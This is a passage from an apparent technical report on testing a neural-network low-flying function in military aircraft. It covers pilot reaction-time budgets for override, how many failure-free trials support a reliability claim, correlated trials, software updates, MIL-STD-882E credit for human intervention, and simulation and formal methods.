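With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a 4 g pull, which leaves 3 g to bend the flight path upwards, the recovery uses up about 1.2 seconds of the available time. That leaves the pilot 2.5 seconds to notice, decide and press the switch. In this simplified calculation, the aircraft just touches the slope, so a real programme would also subtract a safety margin.

| Height and slope | Time to impact | Cost of recovery | Time left for the pilot |
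|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft, 5° slope | 7.5 s | 0.8 s | 6.7 s |
| 500 ft, 10° slope | 3.7 s | 1.2 s | 2.5 s |
| 1,000 ft, 10° slope | 7.5 s | 1.2 s | 6.3 s |

Suppose that unwarned pilots take 1.8 seconds on average to press the switch. Reaction times usually have a long tail, because some pilots are looking elsewhere or need longer to believe what they see. With a typical spread, about 18 per cent of pilots would miss the 2.5-second limit and hit the slope, even though the average time is within it. Five per cent would take more than 3.6 seconds, and 1 per cent more than 5.1 seconds.

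The more often the network fails, the slower the pilot the design must allow for. If it fails in this way once in 10,000 flight hours, and the programme accepts one resulting crash per million hours, at most one pilot in 100 can be too slow. The time budget must then allow for the 99th-percentile response time, 5.1 seconds. With that response time, the function would fail the test at 500 feet over a 10-degree slope. It would pass at 1,000 feet over the same slope, or at 500 feet over slopes of up to 5 degrees.

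The testers can report this as a limit on where the network may fly. Engineers could try to remove the limit by adding an alert, but they would need to test the alert separately with busy pilots. If even a prompt alert leaves the pilot too little time, a monitor has to start the recovery automatically.

Testers should measure the total time a pilot takes to notice, decide and act in each trial, then take the 99th percentile of those totals. Adding separate 99th percentiles for the three steps would usually give too large a figure, because the same pilot is rarely slow at all three. Adding the averages would give only the average total, which doesn't show how long slow pilots take.

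For an uncrewed aircraft, the data link uses part of the same time budget. With a satellite round trip of 0.5 to 2.0 seconds, an operator in the hardest case above would have 0.5 to 2.0 seconds left. Training could not realistically make a human interrupt dependable in that time.

### How many trials are enough

If an override fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the results can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence. It is close to 3/*n*:

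| Trials with no failures | Failure rate ruled out above |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

A single failure raises the total number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent to 473. Testers who fix the software after a failure in the 299th trial cannot rerun only that trial and keep the results of the other 298.

The same calculation applies to pilots who respond too slowly. To support the claim that at least 99 per cent of pilots respond in time, testers need 299 unwarned pilots, all of whom must respond in time. A small programme might test only 59, which would support a claim of 95 per cent if they all did so. If the design depends on 99 per cent of pilots responding in time, the programme must recruit more pilots or change the design so that it depends less on their response.

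#### Correlated trials

Running 15 trials with each of 20 pilots gives 300 results, but they are worth fewer than 300 independent ones. A pilot who misunderstands the switch may fail every time, while a quick pilot may always succeed. If *m* is the number of trials per pilot and *ρ* measures how alike one pilot's results are, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

With 300 trials, 15 per pilot and an assumed *ρ* of 0.3, the effective sample size is about 58. The results would then support a failure rate below about 5 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent in the simple table.

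Trials can be correlated in other ways. A thousand simulator runs in one valley, with one terrain file and one model of the wind, may all share the same error. Testers who press the same switch 2,995 times on one aircraft learn little about a wiring mistake on another. They should spread the trials over pilots, squadrons, terrain and individual aircraft before adding repetitions.

The trials also have to resemble the flying to which the result applies. Testers can use random sampling to estimate a failure rate for the conditions sampled. They also need a deliberate search for failures to find out which cases are dangerous. Because that search includes dangerous cases far more often than they occur in ordinary flying, it can't support a failure rate, and testers should keep its results separate from those of the random trials.

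#### Software updates

Failure-free test results apply only to the software version that produced them. If developers release five versions during a campaign of 2,995 trials, each version gets about 599 trials, which, without a failure, support only the claim that its failure rate is below 0.5 per cent. Retraining makes earlier results especially doubtful, because it can change a learned model's behaviour in situations the developers did not mean to affect.

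If the paddle switch, its wiring and the simple autopilot are separate from the network, engineers can show that retraining has not altered them, so earlier tests of the mechanism still apply. Tests of recognition and time may no longer apply, because the new network might fail more slowly or produce fewer cues. After each update, testers should repeat the search for failures and show a new group of pilots any that look or develop differently from earlier ones.

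MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026 and requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A person must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Testers of a learned function could likewise record the exact version of the network used in every trial.

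### Whether override can replace some testing of the function

Engineers would like to count an override as a safety measure so that they can test the learned function less. To see why, suppose the network fails dangerously in at most one manoeuvre in 1,000, and pilots fail to stop at most one such failure in 100. If the two are independent, a dangerous failure goes unstopped in at most one manoeuvre in 100,000.

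Showing that rate directly would take about 300,000 clean trials. Testing the two parts separately would take 2,995 trials of the network and 299 of the override, or 3,294 in total. The combined result is slightly less certain, since either limit could be wrong, but it needs only about 1% as many trials.

There is also a practical reason to give override some credit. The Department of Defense accepts in the AI guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, but a simple autopilot and a switch are much easier to test than a neural network. Safety pilots and automatic trips like the X-62A's might allow a useful function to enter service years earlier.

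The calculation fails if the same cause defeats both the network and the pilot. Suppose one dangerous failure in ten comes from a false height reading that also appears on the pilot's display, so that the pilot never stops those. The share of failures that the pilot misses rises from 1 per cent to

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.01) = 10.9 per cent.

The aircraft is now in danger about once in 9,200 manoeuvres, eleven times as often as before. The 299 override trials would not reveal this if they all used a correct altimeter. Night, cloud and a heavy workload can have a similar effect by making failures more likely and harder to notice.

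MIL-STD-882E also ranks human intervention low among safety measures. Its order of preference is to eliminate the hazard, reduce it through design changes, add engineered features that interrupt an accident as it develops, provide warning devices, and, last, use procedures and training. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic and critical hazards.

By this ranking, an automatic monitor that starts a climb is an engineered feature. An alert that prompts the pilot to interrupt the network is a warning device. If the network fails silently and the pilot has to notice the failure unaided, the protection is mostly training. The three arrangements deserve very different amounts of credit, even though they might use the same switch and fallback.

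Under the standard, engineers must also validate the effectiveness of every safety measure they select. Adding an override therefore doesn't by itself reduce the testing the function needs. The override needs its own trials, and testers must know how the function fails before they can measure whether pilots recognise its failures.

A reasonable compromise is to let a tested override lower the reliability that the function itself must demonstrate, but never the effort spent searching for the function's failures. Engineers should assume the highest override failure rate that the trials can't rule out, which is 1 per cent after 299 trials without a failure, rather than the observed rate of zero. They should give the override no credit for failures that pilots have not faced in testing, faults that also mislead the pilot, or situations in which the pilot may be unconscious.

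For the low-flying function, this would allow credit for the pilot at 1,000 feet if enough unwarned pilots pass. At 500 feet over steep ground, it would allow no credit for the pilot, because too many pilots would respond late, but it could still allow credit for a separate automatic monitor.

Engineers could set this out in the kind of framework that Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose for the Pentagon's AI, which requires evidence for each claim about a system. To claim that "the pilot will intervene", they would have to specify after which failure, at what height and within how many seconds. Reviewers could see at once if the only evidence came from a test pilot who was expecting the failure.

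#### What simulation and formal methods can add

Simulation lets testers combine conditions that they could never safely combine in flight. They can measure the reaction times of surprised pilots, draw one at random for each run, and pair it with a random slope, speed and failure. A hundred thousand runs would show which combinations lead to a crash. But if testers measured only 59 pilots, they can only guess the reaction time of the slowest pilot in 1,000, however many simulations they run.

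The Department of Defense notes that the automated tools for this kind of search for failures also assume an accredited simulated environment, meaning one that officials have approved for the purpose. Otherwise the search may find errors in the simulator and miss those in the network.

Formal methods use mathematics to establish what software can and can't do. They suit the switching logic particularly well. If the function has four modes, the switches have three positions and six inputs can each be valid or invalid, there are

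4 × 3 × 2⁶ = 768

combinations. Flying all of them would be impractical, but a computer can check every one, along with the possible sequences between them. Engineers might ask it to prove that a single press always disconnects the network, or that the network never re-engages below its minimum height. A similar check could have found the C-130J's vanishing TAWS message, provided that someone had written down the rule it broke.

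Applying these methods to the network itself is harder, although the department says they can sometimes put a limit on a trained model's worst error. If engineers could prove that, below 600 feet, the network never commands a descent steeper than 2 degrees, testers would know how quickly such a failure can develop and how long a pilot has to stop it. The proof would hold only for the inputs and aircraft model the engineers specified, and testers would still need to test busy pilots who aren't expecting the failure to find out whether they notice a 2-degree descent in time.
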